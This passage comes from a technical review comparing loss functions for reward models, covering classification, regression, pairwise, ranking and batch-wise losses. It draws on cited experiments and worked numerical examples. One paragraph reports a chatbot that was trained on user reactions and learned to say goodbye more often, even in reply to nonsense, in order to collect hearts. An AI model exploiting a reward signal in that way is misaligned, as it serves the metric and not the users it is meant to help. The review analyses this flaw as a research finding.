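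The reward models were small neural networks that took as input an embedding, a fixed numerical summary of the prompt and response. One version used the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other learned to classify single responses. The team also tried LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees. For the final test, a language model wrote 500 responses to each new prompt, the reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the team looked up that response's true score.

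Classification generally did better, but the result depended on label quality. In tests with 40,000 annotations and error rates from 5% to 38%, the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors became more common, the classifiers' performance fell less. With the noise fixed at a fairly high level (β = 1), classification consistently did better as the number of annotations varied from 5,000 to 40,000. Each result used five random seeds.

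This conflicts with the Skywork-Reward ablation, in which cross-entropy scored 6.2 points below the plain pairwise loss. Several differences could account for the conflict:

- Another reward model chose most of the winners in the Skywork data. If those labels were more than 90% correct, the two sets of results would agree about which loss is better.
- Sun and colleagues drew both responses to a prompt from the same language model, so all responses to a prompt faced similar opponents. This is the condition under which win probabilities give the right order.
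- Their networks worked on fixed embeddings, while developers usually train the underlying language model as well. A loss can then change the representation and not only the final scores.
- Selecting the best of 500 responses tests the order at the very top of the range, and a model can do this well without having the best accuracy on ordinary pairs.

The pattern across noise levels also fits the theory poorly. The theorem about noisy labels is strongest when annotators are right more than 90% of the time, but classification did worse than Bradley-Terry in that range. Classification's advantage at higher noise was found experimentally and has no clear explanation. The comparison between the two neural networks is more informative here than the one with LightGBM, which changes the type of model as well as the loss.

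### What happens when the pairs are taken apart

Han and colleagues needed to know whether a reward model trained on separate reactions could rank two answers to the same message. They tested this on Anthropic's Helpful dataset, which consists of preference pairs, by training three reward models:

| Training data | Loss | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pairs | Bradley-Terry | Best of the three |
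| Complete pairs, both responses in the same batch | Cross-entropy | Below Bradley-Terry |
| One response from each pair, chosen at random | Cross-entropy | 3% below Bradley-Terry |

In the last version, each prompt appears with a single response, labelled 1 if it was preferred and 0 if it was rejected. The gap to Bradley-Terry narrowed during training and became marginal after 100,000 samples. This version changed the loss and also discarded half of the responses, so the 3% drop combines the effects of both changes. The middle version keeps all the responses and changes only the loss.

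This is encouraging for anyone who has only unpaired feedback, but the test was easier than learning from real feedback would be. Its labels came from comparing two responses to the same prompt, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, so every prompt was as likely to supply a 1 as a 0. Real reactions also depend on the user's mood, the topic and the earlier conversation. Han and colleagues point out that a model may have difficulty isolating how much the latest response contributed.

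They trained their full-scale reward model from Llama 3 8B on a million conversations. Given a random message that received a Love reaction and a random one that did not, it scored the loved message higher about 85% of the time. A model could do well on this measure just by recognising which kinds of conversation get Love reactions. In a better test, the team ran ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the observed changes in real users' Love reactions.

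When the team then trained a chatbot to score highly, Love reactions rose by 28% in the most aggressive version, but the share of messages containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%. The chatbot sometimes said goodbye in reply to nonsense. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model could not distinguish a good reply from a reply sent at a friendly moment. Comparing two replies to the same message would at least have controlled for when the reply was sent.

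### Regression on ratings

Some datasets contain a numerical rating for each response, which says more than a good/bad label. Pointwise regression trains the reward model to reproduce the rating z:

L = (r − z)²

Like cross-entropy, this loss handles each response separately. Developers who have ratings can choose between it and a pairwise loss, because any two responses to the same prompt with different ratings also form a preference pair.

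The largest reported gap between the two comes from image editing. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 9,557 editing instructions, each with an image to edit. Trained annotators rated seven edited versions per instruction from 1 to 4, once for following the instruction and once for visual quality. This gives 21 possible pairs per instruction, or about 200,000 in total. The team trained reward models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. The table also includes that model's results as a judge without this training.

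| Benchmark | No reward training | Regression | Pairwise, shared output head | Pairwise, separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 40.48 | 49.62 | 60.17 | 63.97 |
| AURORA-Bench | 38.62 | 42.38 | 56.75 | 59.50 |
| ImagenHub | 18.59 | 13.40 | 32.65 | 36.18 |
| EditReward-Bench | 29.75 | 22.73 | 36.78 | 36.78 |

The ImagenHub figures are rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies in percent. "Heads" are the final layers that produce the scores for the two rating dimensions.

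Wu and colleagues conclude that modelling relative preferences works better than regressing on absolute scores. Their pairwise model did better on all four benchmarks, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The pairwise loss gives each score an uncertainty as well as a value, while the regression loss trains only the value. They do not say which type of head the regression model used, and the choice of head alone changed the pairwise result on GenAI-Bench by 3.8 points. On two of the benchmarks, regression also did worse than the model with no reward training. This would be unusual if regression were only a slightly worse method, so the regression model may have had some other problem, such as poor tuning.

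HelpSteer2-Preference made a closer comparison for text by adding preference judgements to responses that already had ratings, so that both methods could be trained on matched data. The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model performed about equally well, and the project's final reward model combined the two approaches.

### When differences are provably better than ratings

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, set out to explain why such comparisons disagree. They note that pairwise training beat regression in work on mathematical reasoning and on speech quality, while on Atari games neither was consistently better. Their analysis covers two losses that use the same ratings. Value regression is the squared loss above. Value difference regression takes two responses to the same prompt and fits the gap between their ratings:

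L = ((r₁ − r₂) − (z₁ − z₂))²

Value regression and value difference regression can rank the same responses differently. Suppose a reward model can use only the length of a response. An easy question has answers of 1 and 2 paragraphs, which people rate 8 and 9. A hard question has answers of 5 and 6 paragraphs, which they rate 2 and 3. The longer answer to each question is rated one point higher, but the answers to the hard question are both longer and rated lower than those to the easy one. Value regression therefore fits a line that falls by 1.35 points per paragraph, and it ranks both pairs wrongly. Value difference regression fits only the rating differences within each question, so it finds a gain of 1 point per paragraph and ranks both pairs correctly.

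The theorem generalises this. Its central assumption is that the true rating splits into two parts:

true rating = f(x, y) + b(x)

The reward model must be able to represent f, the part that depends on the response. The part b depends only on the prompt and can be anything, including something the model cannot represent. In the example, b is the difficulty of the question.

The data contain n prompts with k rated responses each, so N = nk ratings in total. Lee and colleagues derive upper limits on the error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average, since only that error affects the order of responses. If training chooses among a finite number M of possible reward functions, the limits are, leaving out constant factors:

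Value regression: 2ε + ((F² + FR)/n + s²/N) · log(M/δ)

Value difference regression: (F²/n + (s² + FR)/N) · log(M/δ)

F is the largest score the model can give, R is the largest rating, s² is the variance of the noise in the ratings, and δ is the allowed probability that the limit fails. The important term is ε, the smallest mean squared error that any of the M functions could achieve on the complete ratings. It is above zero whenever the model cannot represent b, and more data does not reduce it, but taking differences removes it. With differences, the term FR is also divided by N instead of n, so extra responses per prompt help more.

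Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which value regression does badly, because an upper limit alone does not prove that it does. In this case, value regression fails to choose the best responses even with many prompts, while value difference regression succeeds with a probability that quickly approaches 1.

For linear reward models, which add up weighted features of the response, neither method is always better. Differences still remove the error from b. But if b causes no error, absolute ratings can be more efficient, because differences are uninformative when all the responses to a prompt are alike. If only 1% of responses have the one property that matters, most pairs contain two responses without it, and their difference gives no information about its value. In an example of this kind from the paper, one term in the error limit contains a factor of about 50 for differences and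 about 4 for ratings. That term shrinks as 1/N², so the disadvantage matters mainly in small datasets.

Lee and colleagues reproduced the trade-off in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses to each. They measured regret, the gap in true value between the best available response and the one the reward model selects. When the responses to a prompt differed in the important property only 2% of the time and prompts had no offset, value regression had the lower regret by 0.004. The loss on differences had the lower regret by 0.019 with a moderate offset of 0.5, and by 0.249 with an offset of 2. A mixture of the two losses did nearly as well as the better one in almost every setting. They chose the weighting that best predicted rating differences on held-out prompts.

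They then tried real text. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models rated them. They trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts, with between 2 and 512 rated responses per prompt, and used them to select responses for the other 200. With 64 or more responses per prompt, using differences gave clearly lower regret for all three sources of ratings. At 512, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64, using differences had no consistent advantage, and an ordinary preference dataset has only two responses per prompt.

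Two of the three sources were Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Their pairwise training leaves the offset of each prompt undetermined, which favours learning from differences. This cannot fully explain the reductions, because the largest came with the third source. The paper also reports a test on competition mathematics, in which search guided by a preference-trained model found 16 correct answers out of 100, against 15 for a regression-trained model. With a larger network, the scores were 13 and 10 respectively. These gaps are too small to be strong evidence, since each model had only one search run.

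### How much of the disagreement the theorem explains

The direction of *EditReward*'s result is consistent with the theorem. Some editing instructions are harder than others, so ratings vary between instructions for reasons unrelated to which edit is best. But these offsets would have to be very harmful to make a trained model perform worse than an untrained one, and a large network should be able to learn much of them from the instruction and the original image.

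The theorem is less useful for good/bad labels that come from preference pairs. If such labels replace the ratings in the earlier example of short and long answers, each question has one good answer, the longer one, and one bad answer. The difficulty of the question no longer affects the labels, and a model trained with cross-entropy correctly learns that longer is better. But if users instead give a thumbs up to anything they would rate above 5 and a thumbs down to the rest, both answers to the easy question get a thumbs up and both answers to the hard one get a thumbs down. The model then learns that shorter is better and ranks both pairs wrongly.

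This may be why Han and colleagues lost so little accuracy when they split pairs into separately labelled responses, and it suggests that the same experiment with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would lose more. It doesn't explain the two biggest results on preference labels. Cross-entropy fell 6.2 points behind in the Skywork ablation even though every prompt had one good and one bad response. Sun and colleagues' classifiers beat Bradley-Terry under noise without the absolute ratings that give value regression its advantage in the theorem. Lee and colleagues leave to future work both the Bradley-Terry loss and the question of whether real ratings split into the two parts that their proof assumes.

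## The case for training on all ranked responses to a prompt together

When a single annotator ranks nine responses to a prompt, the ranking contains 36 pairwise comparisons. A group loss can therefore use many more comparisons than the one in an ordinary preference pair, without assuming how responses to different prompts compare.

### How InstructGPT grouped its comparisons

OpenAI had labellers rank between K = 4 and K = 9 responses to each prompt to collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts in the dataset would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

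Scattering these pairs through the dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass. With K = 9, each response appears in 8 of the 36 pairs, so it can contribute to 8 separate updates. This had much the same effect as repeating the data, which also tended to make the team's reward models overfit.

The 36 pairs also contain less information than 36 separate judgements. If a ranking places A above B and B above C, it also places A above C, so the third comparison adds nothing. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 independent yes-or-no judgements.

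The solution was to process all the pairs from one prompt together. The network scores each of the nine responses once, the loss compares all 36 pairs of scores, and training makes one update from the result. This takes 9 forward passes (runs of the network on one response), while processing each pair separately would take 72. For K = 9, the loss is

L = −(1/36) · sum over all 36 pairs of log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

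Each term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Grouping changes when the network processes each pair and how much the pair counts, but not the loss on the pair. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every ranking the same weight. Without this division, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

Ouyang and colleagues report much better validation accuracy with grouping but don't say how much better. *Cheems* adopted a similar batching scheme for its Chinese reward models. These results support keeping related pairs together. Developers can do this with the plain pairwise loss.

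The pairs in a long ranking also all reflect one labeller's opinions. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, a second labeller would reverse about 10 of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine. Adding more labellers would average out personal taste, but having the same labeller rank more responses would not.

### A loss for the complete ranking

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. If we number the responses from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

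P(ranking) = product over k = 1, …, K − 1 of e^(r_k) / (e^(r_k) + … + e^(r_K))

Taking the negative logarithm gives the Plackett-Luce loss:

L = sum over k = 1, …, K − 1 of [log(e^(r_k) + … + e^(r_K)) − r_k]

With two responses, the product contains only one choice, so the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged, regardless of the number of responses.

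Suppose a reward model gives three responses the scores 2, 1 and 0, in the same order as the annotator's ranking. The first choice has probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.665, and the second has probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.731. The ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, so its loss is 0.721.

Developers can also train on the same ranking in two simpler ways. They can split it into pairs, as OpenAI did, and average the Bradley-Terry losses. Or they can keep only the first choice and ignore the order of the other responses. This best-only loss is the cross-entropy of a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities:

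L = −log [e^(r_1) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_K))]

This cross-entropy compares the responses with each other, unlike the class-wise cross-entropy in the previous section.

| | Plackett-Luce | Mean over pairs | Best only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for scores 2, 1, 0 | 0.721 | 0.251 | 0.408 |
| Loss for three equal scores | 1.792 | 0.693 | 1.099 |
| Push on the best response | 0.335 up | 0.129 up | 0.335 up |
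| Push on the second response | 0.024 up | 0 | 0.245 down |
| Push on the third response | 0.359 down | 0.129 down | 0.090 down |

The values of these losses don't show which one is best, because each loss is based on the probability of a different event. Plackett-Luce uses the probability of one order out of six, the best-only loss uses the probability of one winner out of three, and each pair loss uses the probability of one outcome out of two. The mean over pairs has the lowest value, but summing the three pair losses instead gives 0.753, the highest of the three values, even though the same scores minimise the sum and the mean. Finding out which loss is better requires experiments that train models with each loss and test them in the same way.

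Plackett-Luce and the split pairs both mainly raise the best response's score and lower the worst's. The best-only loss lowers the second response's score more than the third's, because it lowers each losing score in proportion to the exponential of that score. This pulls the losing scores together regardless of their correct order. If the model swapped the scores of the second and third responses, the best-only loss would stay at 0.408, while the Plackett-Luce loss would rise to 1.721 and the mean loss over the split pairs to 0.584.

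### What theory predicts

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that people rank responses exactly as the Plackett-Luce model describes, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. They prove that the full-ranking loss and the split-pair loss both recover the true weights as the number of rankings n grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

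Splitting a ranking into pairs works under these assumptions because any two responses in a Plackett-Luce ranking follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so each pair term is correct by itself. The split-pair loss's only error is treating the pairs as independent. Three independent comparisons among A, B and C have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, and the Plackett-Luce loss accounts for this because its model gives probability only to rankings.

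Zhu and colleagues show that, for large n, the full-ranking loss is more efficient than splitting, meaning that its estimates vary less from one dataset to another. Their upper bound on its error in a finite dataset has an extra factor of K² compared with the bound for splitting, which they attribute to a loose proof. In simulations with between 10 and 500 rankings and three random features, the full-ranking loss had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4.

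The size of the advantage is easy to calculate when all the responses are equally good. The variance of the split-pair estimate, divided by the variance of the full-ranking estimate, is then

4(K + 1)(K − H) / (3K(K − 1)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

This ratio is 1.06 for K = 4 and 1.14 for K = 9, so splitting would need 14% more rankings of nine responses to reach the same precision. In this case the ratio stays below 4/3 however long the rankings are. The ratio can be different when some responses are better than others, but the example suggests that a developer who splits rankings may lose little precision.

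Keeping only the winner discards much more information. In the same case, a full ranking carries 2.6 times as much information about the scores as the winner alone for K = 4, and 6.9 times as much for K = 9. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) compares how hard it is to learn from these two kinds of feedback, but does not resolve the question for feedback between the two, such as rankings of only the top few choices.

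Assuming fixed features is equivalent to training only the final layer. When developers also train the rest of the network, a more efficient estimate of the final layer's weights does not guarantee better features.

### Why splitting can still do better

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Lee, Yi and Oh, who conclude that longer rankings can in theory make learning more efficient if the items to rank are informative. But they also conclude that, in practice, splitting the rankings into pairs can perform better than the Plackett-Luce loss and require less computation.

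One possible reason is that people do not rank responses the way the Plackett-Luce model assumes. Under the model, the odds of choosing one response over another do not depend on the other responses in the list. Near-copies break this assumption. Suppose annotators rank response B against A1 and A2, which are almost identical. Half prefer B to both copies, and the other half prefer both copies to B. They all order the two copies at random.

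In a direct comparison, B beats either copy half the time, so all three should have the same score. The three losses disagree about this:

| Loss | Best-fitting score of B, relative to A1 and A2 |
|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | −0.25 |
| Split pairs | 0 |
| Best only | +0.69 |

The best-only loss gives B a higher score because B comes first in half of the rankings and each copy comes first in only a quarter. Plackett-Luce must also fit the copies often finishing next to each other, and its closest fit scores B too low. Splitting the rankings into pairs gives the right answer because each pair is fitted separately. Preference accuracy is also measured on pairs, so in this case the split-pair loss matches the test better. Several responses sampled from one language model can easily include near-copies, although no experiment described here measures how often they cause this error.

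Rankings can also become less reliable as they get longer. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people to rank no more than seven options, because people can hold only so much information in mind. Katkuri and colleagues note that people may struggle to complete a ranking when the differences are subtle. An annotator who must rank two equally good responses has to put one first, and both the Plackett-Luce and split-pair losses treat that order as a real preference.

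### The same rankings with two losses

Katkuri and colleagues ran the closest comparison of the full-ranking and split-pair losses. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. Instead of a human annotator, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, ranked three, four or five images of the scene by how close the task was to completion. They trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the robot.

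For each ranking length, the team changed only the loss and kept the same sampling procedure and number of rankings, four per round of training. The table shows the robot's success rate in percent, averaged over five training runs, first for Plackett-Luce and then for split pairs.

| Images ranked | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 / 83 | 40 / 44 | 22 / 36 |
| 4 | 86 / 84 | 48 / 52 | 41 / 45 |
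| 5 | 81 / 89 | 54 / 47 | 26 / 7 |

Splitting rankings into pairs had the higher average in six of the nine comparisons, but results varied widely between runs. With rankings of five images, for example, the split-pair runs on the door task succeeded 0, 10, 25, 100 and 100% of the time. The largest difference favouring Plackett-Luce, 26% against 7% on the button task, had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after the team corrected for making nine comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues still suggest that keeping the complete ranking can help when it contains more items, but their data are too noisy to establish this.

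Longer rankings did not clearly help either. When GPT-5.6 Luna compared only two images at a time, the robot succeeded 89% of the time on the drawer, 39% on the door and 38% on the button. Four requests to the model per round produced four pairs with this method, compared with 40 when each request ranked five images. Any benefit from the extra 36 pairs was too small to detect with five runs.

The choice of images may have mattered more than the choice of loss. In a smaller test on the drawer task, with one ranking per round and three runs, the Plackett-Luce version's success rate rose from 27% with images drawn at random to 93% with images chosen to show different stages of progress. Three runs are very few, but the difference is much larger than any between the two losses on the same task.

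All these figures measure the robot's performance, which also depends on how well it learned from the rewards. Katkuri and colleagues do not report the reward models' preference accuracy, so we can't tell from their study which loss ranked held-out images better.

### The full ranking against the best response only

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the Plackett-Luce and best-only losses on preference accuracy. Its reward model scores responses to questions about images and videos. The model processes the prompt and all the responses in one pass and gives each response its own score, so the score of any response after the first can depend on the earlier ones. The team shuffled the responses during training to stop the model from favouring particular positions.

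For the ablation, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 73,000 examples and changed only the loss. The scores are percentages. In the two MR²Bench tests, the model must pick the best of four responses, and in the others it compares pairs.

| Benchmark | Best only | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 62.1 | 55.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 88.8 | 88.2 |
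| MR²Bench-Image | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| VideoRewardBench | 64.3 | 67.5 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 47.1 | 47.3 |
| Average | 64.8 | 63.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that learning to identify the best response works better than modelling the full order, but the evidence is weak. The one-point gap in the average comes entirely from VL-RewardBench; without it, Plackett-Luce would average 65.4 and the best-only loss 65.3. On the two tests with four responses, where one might expect the choice of group loss to matter most, the two losses differ by two images out of 240 and one video question out of 495. Replacing the activation function in the model's scoring layers, a minor design choice, also changed the average by about a point.

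The training data limited how far the two losses could differ. In the full collection of 436,000 examples, only 35.1% had more than two responses. For the others, the best-only loss, the Plackett-Luce loss and the Bradley-Terry loss are identical. If the smaller training set had a similar mix, the losses were identical on almost two-thirds of its examples. Still, the result suggests that the information lost by keeping only the winner mattered less here than the theoretical comparison implies.

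The same paper reports a larger difference between a model that reads all the responses together, which averaged 64.8, and one that reads each response separately and uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which averaged 54.0. With a different base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1 and 63.0. These comparisons support letting a reward model read competing responses together. Because they change the network's input as well as the loss, they do not show that a group loss would improve a model that scores each response separately.

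Reading the responses together also saves computation, because the network processes a long video only once. With four responses, the model was up to 3.9 times faster. When Yang and colleagues used the two kinds of reward model to train a language model, the one that read responses together gave better results on open-ended questions, but the two reward models again differed in the same two ways. *ReNCE* (2026) uses group comparisons to train a language model itself, so its results are evidence about policy training, not reward model training.

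### Matching all the score differences

With enough comparisons per prompt, developers can estimate how much better one response is than another and train on the size of the gap. Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for photo cropping in *CropReward*. For each of 1,019 photographs, they collected 14 crops from different models and added the original. People could declare ties, and they judged all 105 pairs among the 15 versions directly, so the data do not depend on one person ranking all 15 consistently.

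The team fitted a Bradley-Terry model with ties to the 105 judgements for each photograph. This gave every version a preference score u based on 14 comparisons. They fixed the original's score at 0, so a positive score means that people tended to prefer the crop to the original. They then trained a reward model in three ways:

- Score regression fits each preference score u directly.
- Pairwise ranking uses the logistic loss on the winner of each pair and leaves out ties.
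- Difference matching makes r_i − r_j as close as possible to u_i − u_j for all 105 pairs, including ties.

The last method resembles the value difference regression in the previous section, extended to every pair in a large group. It may seem to provide seven times as many training targets as score regression, 105 instead of 15, but the differences contain no new information. Write e_i = r_i − u_i for the error on version i, and ē for the average error on the photograph. For a squared loss,

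sum over all pairs of (e_i − e_j)² = K · sum over i of (e_i − ē)²

Matching all the differences is therefore the same as fitting the individual scores after subtracting each photograph's average error. Errors in the overall level don't affect the loss, as in value difference regression. Sheng and colleagues use a loss that is squared for small errors and grows more slowly for large ones, so the equation is exact only when all the errors in the differences are small.

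The table shows results on 100 general photographs and 100 portraits that the team kept out of training. "Pairs" is the share of the 105 judgements that the model predicted correctly, including ties, so it differs slightly from ordinary preference accuracy. "Best" is how often the model ranked people's favourite of the 15 first, which guessing would achieve about 7% of the time.

| Method | General, pairs | Portraits, pairs | General, best | Portraits, best |
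|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score regression | 75.5% | 76.4% | 26% | 25% |
| Pairwise ranking | 75.5% | 77.0% | 28% | 26% |
| Difference matching | 76.1% | 77.7% | 30% | 32% |
| Difference matching, original photograph hidden | 70.6% | 71.0% | 18% | 13% |

Difference matching did best on nine of the ten measures in the paper, which is more convincing than a lead on any single measure. But the gains are small. Its accuracy on pairs was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher than that of pairwise ranking, and its improvements of 2 and 6 points in finding the best crop correspond to two and six photographs. The paper also does not report repeated training runs.

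The pairwise baseline also had less information because it did not use ties or the size of a preference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including more pairs. Pairwise ranking already used every pair with a winner, and difference matching mainly added how far apart people placed the two crops. The comparison is closer to the experiments with graded preferences than to a test of group losses.

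Score regression came close to the other methods, which fits the explanation about the average error. The original photograph always has a preference score of 0, and the model receives it alongside the crop. This common reference point makes the overall level easier to predict than it is for a text reward model, which must fit ratings for both easy and hard prompts. When the team hid the original and kept difference matching, the share of correctly predicted pairs fell by 5.5 points for general photographs and 6.7 for portraits, about nine times the gain from replacing pairwise ranking with difference matching.

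## The case for comparing responses across the whole batch

A reward model processes 128 responses to score a mini-batch of 64 preference pairs. The pairwise loss uses these scores for 64 comparisons. A batch-wise loss compares each of the 64 preferred responses with each of the 64 rejected ones, which gives 4,096 comparisons from the same scores. Annotators made only 64 of these comparisons. The other 4,032 are inferred by assuming that a preferred response to one prompt should score higher than a rejected response to another.

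### Two batch-wise losses

One option is to average the Bradley-Terry loss over every combination. For a batch of B pairs, this gives

L = (1/B²) · sum over all i and j of −log σ(r⁺ᵢ − r⁻ⱼ)

The terms with i = j are the judged pairs, and the rest compare responses to different prompts.

The other option uses a softmax. It sets each preferred response against all B rejected responses at once:

L = −(1/B) · sum over all i of log [e^(r⁺ᵢ) / (e^(r⁺ᵢ) + e^(r⁻₁) + … + e^(r⁻_B))]

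This has the form of InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss. *Syntriever* (Kim and Baek, 2025) describes its use in training search systems. Each query in a batch has one relevant passage, and the loss treats the other queries' passages as irrelevant, or "negatives". Developers usually divide the scores by a constant called the temperature. A low temperature makes the loss concentrate on the highest-scoring negatives.

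The two prompts from the first section, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0 for A and 0.5 and −0.5 for B, give four combinations:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference | Logistic loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.0 | 0.313 | Annotator |
| B | B | 1.0 | 0.313 | Annotator |
| A | B | 2.5 | 0.079 | Inferred |
| B | A | −0.5 | 0.974 | Inferred |

The mean loss is 0.420, compared with 0.313 for the pairwise loss. More than half of the total comes from the last row, a comparison that nobody made. The softmax version gives 0.372 for A's preferred response and 1.104 for B's, with a mean of 0.738.

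The next table shows the push on each score, before averaging over the two prompts.

| Response | Pairwise | Logistic, all combinations | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | 0.27 up | 0.17 up | 0.31 up |
| A, rejected | 0.27 down | 0.45 down | 0.80 down |
| B, preferred | 0.27 up | 0.45 up | 0.67 up |
| B, rejected | 0.27 down | 0.17 down | 0.18 down |

Both batch-wise losses mainly push the score of B's preferred response above that of A's rejected one. This lowers A's average score and raises B's, while the pairwise loss leaves both averages unchanged.

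### More comparisons and a common scale

The extra comparisons add almost no computation, because nearly all of it goes into running the network rather than subtracting scores. The loss also compares each rejected response with 64 chosen responses instead of one, so a rejected response with an unusually high score receives a strong correction. Kim and Baek cite evidence that contrastive learning improves with more negatives. However, the 4,096 comparisons contain no more human judgement than the 64 labels they come from.

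The second attraction of a batch-wise loss is that it puts different prompts' scores on a common scale, whereas the pairwise loss leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores undetermined. If we add 10 to both of B's scores, the logistic batch-wise loss rises from 0.420 to 2.03 and the softmax version from 0.738 to 3.91. A common scale could help a developer who wants to filter responses to many prompts with a single threshold.

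What the common scale measures is less obvious. In a large batch, nearly every comparison sets a random preferred response against a random rejected one. Let p⁺(x, y) be how often a prompt and response occur among the preferred examples, and p⁻(x, y) how often they occur among the rejected ones. Given responses a and b, one from each class, the odds that a is the preferred one are p⁺(a) · p⁻(b) to p⁺(b) · p⁻(a). The logistic loss on these comparisons is therefore lowest when

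r(x, y) = log [p⁺(x, y) / p⁻(x, y)] + constant

The softmax version has the same ideal scores, and so does cross-entropy on separate good and bad labels, except that cross-entropy also fixes the constant. A reward model trained with a batch-wise loss on ordinary preference pairs therefore scores responses by how likely they are to beat a rival, as a classifier does. Both rank the responses to a prompt correctly if all of those responses face similar opponents.

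In the example, adding 1.5 to both of B's scores gives the two prompts the same pair of scores, 2.0 and 1.0. This lowers the logistic batch-wise loss from 0.420 to 0.313 and the softmax version from 0.738 to 0.551, whether or not the responses to B are as good as the responses to A.

### When an inferred comparison is false

A rejected response to an easy prompt can be better than a preferred response to a hard one. If the rejected response to one prompt is a usable recipe and the preferred response to another is a wrong proof, comparing them across the batch trains the reward model to score the wrong proof higher.

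In a batch of complete pairs, false comparisons partly cancel. Every inferred comparison has a mirror image, and their two differences add up to the differences within the judged pairs:

(r⁺ᵢ − r⁻ⱼ) + (r⁺ⱼ − r⁻ᵢ) = (r⁺ᵢ − r⁻ᵢ) + (r⁺ⱼ − r⁻ⱼ)

Any offset a prompt adds to both of its scores cancels in the sum, but not in the loss, because the loss penalises a misordered comparison more than it rewards a well-ordered one.

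In the earlier example, the model sees only length and gives w points per paragraph. The preferred answers have 2 and 6 paragraphs, and the rejected ones have 1 and 5. The pairwise loss keeps falling as w grows. The batch-wise logistic loss also compares the 2-paragraph winner with the 5-paragraph loser, which the model fits worse as w grows, so this loss is lowest at w = 0.24. At that value the model still ranks both pairs correctly, but it gives the labellers' choices a probability of only 0.56. When a model has several features, fitting comparisons between prompts can also change how it ranks answers, because it may favour a feature that varies little between prompts over one that predicts preferences better within each prompt.

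This objection applies to inferred comparisons. If the labels really are comparable across prompts, the extra comparisons are as sound as the labels themselves.

### Image ratings on a shared scale

Research on image quality offers a cleaner test, because its datasets often contain a rating for every image. In *Content-Diverse Comparisons improve IQA*, Thong, Costa Pereira and colleagues (2022) trained networks to score a distorted image, such as a blurred or heavily compressed photograph, given the undistorted original. Their training data, KADID-10k, contains 10,125 distorted images with average ratings from human observers. These ratings determine which of two images should score higher even when the images show different things, such as a blurred face and a compressed landscape.

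The team kept the Bradley-Terry loss and changed which images in a mini-batch it compared:

- Fixed pairs compare two distorted versions of the same original. A batch of 64 images gives 32 comparisons.
- All pairs with similar content fill the batch with versions of one original and compare every two of them. A batch of 64 would give 2,016 comparisons, but the batch cannot be larger than the number of distorted versions available.
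- All pairs with differing content compare every two images in the batch, whatever they show. A batch of 64 gives 2,016 comparisons.

They then measured how well the scores correlated with human ratings on three other datasets. Spearman and Kendall correlations depend only on the order of the scores, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Comparisons | LIVE, Spearman | CSIQ, Spearman | TID2013, Spearman | TID2013, Kendall |
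|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, similar content | 0.966 | 0.952 | 0.892 | 0.709 |
| All pairs, differing content | 0.968 | 0.954 | 0.897 | 0.717 |

Mixing content improved all nine correlations that Thong and colleagues measured, but only by 0.002 to 0.008. They also report that comparing all same-content pairs ranked more images correctly on average than fixed pairs did. This difference could also be tiny. On CSIQ, the Kendall correlation was 0.807 with fixed pairs and 0.805 with all same-content pairs.

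They also added three terms that reward a high correlation between the scores and the ratings across the batch. With all three, the Spearman correlation on TID2013 rose from 0.897 to 0.907. These terms depend on large batches. When they reduced the batch size from 64 to 8, performance on TID2013 fell by up to 5.06%.

### Whole-batch ranking with automatic labels

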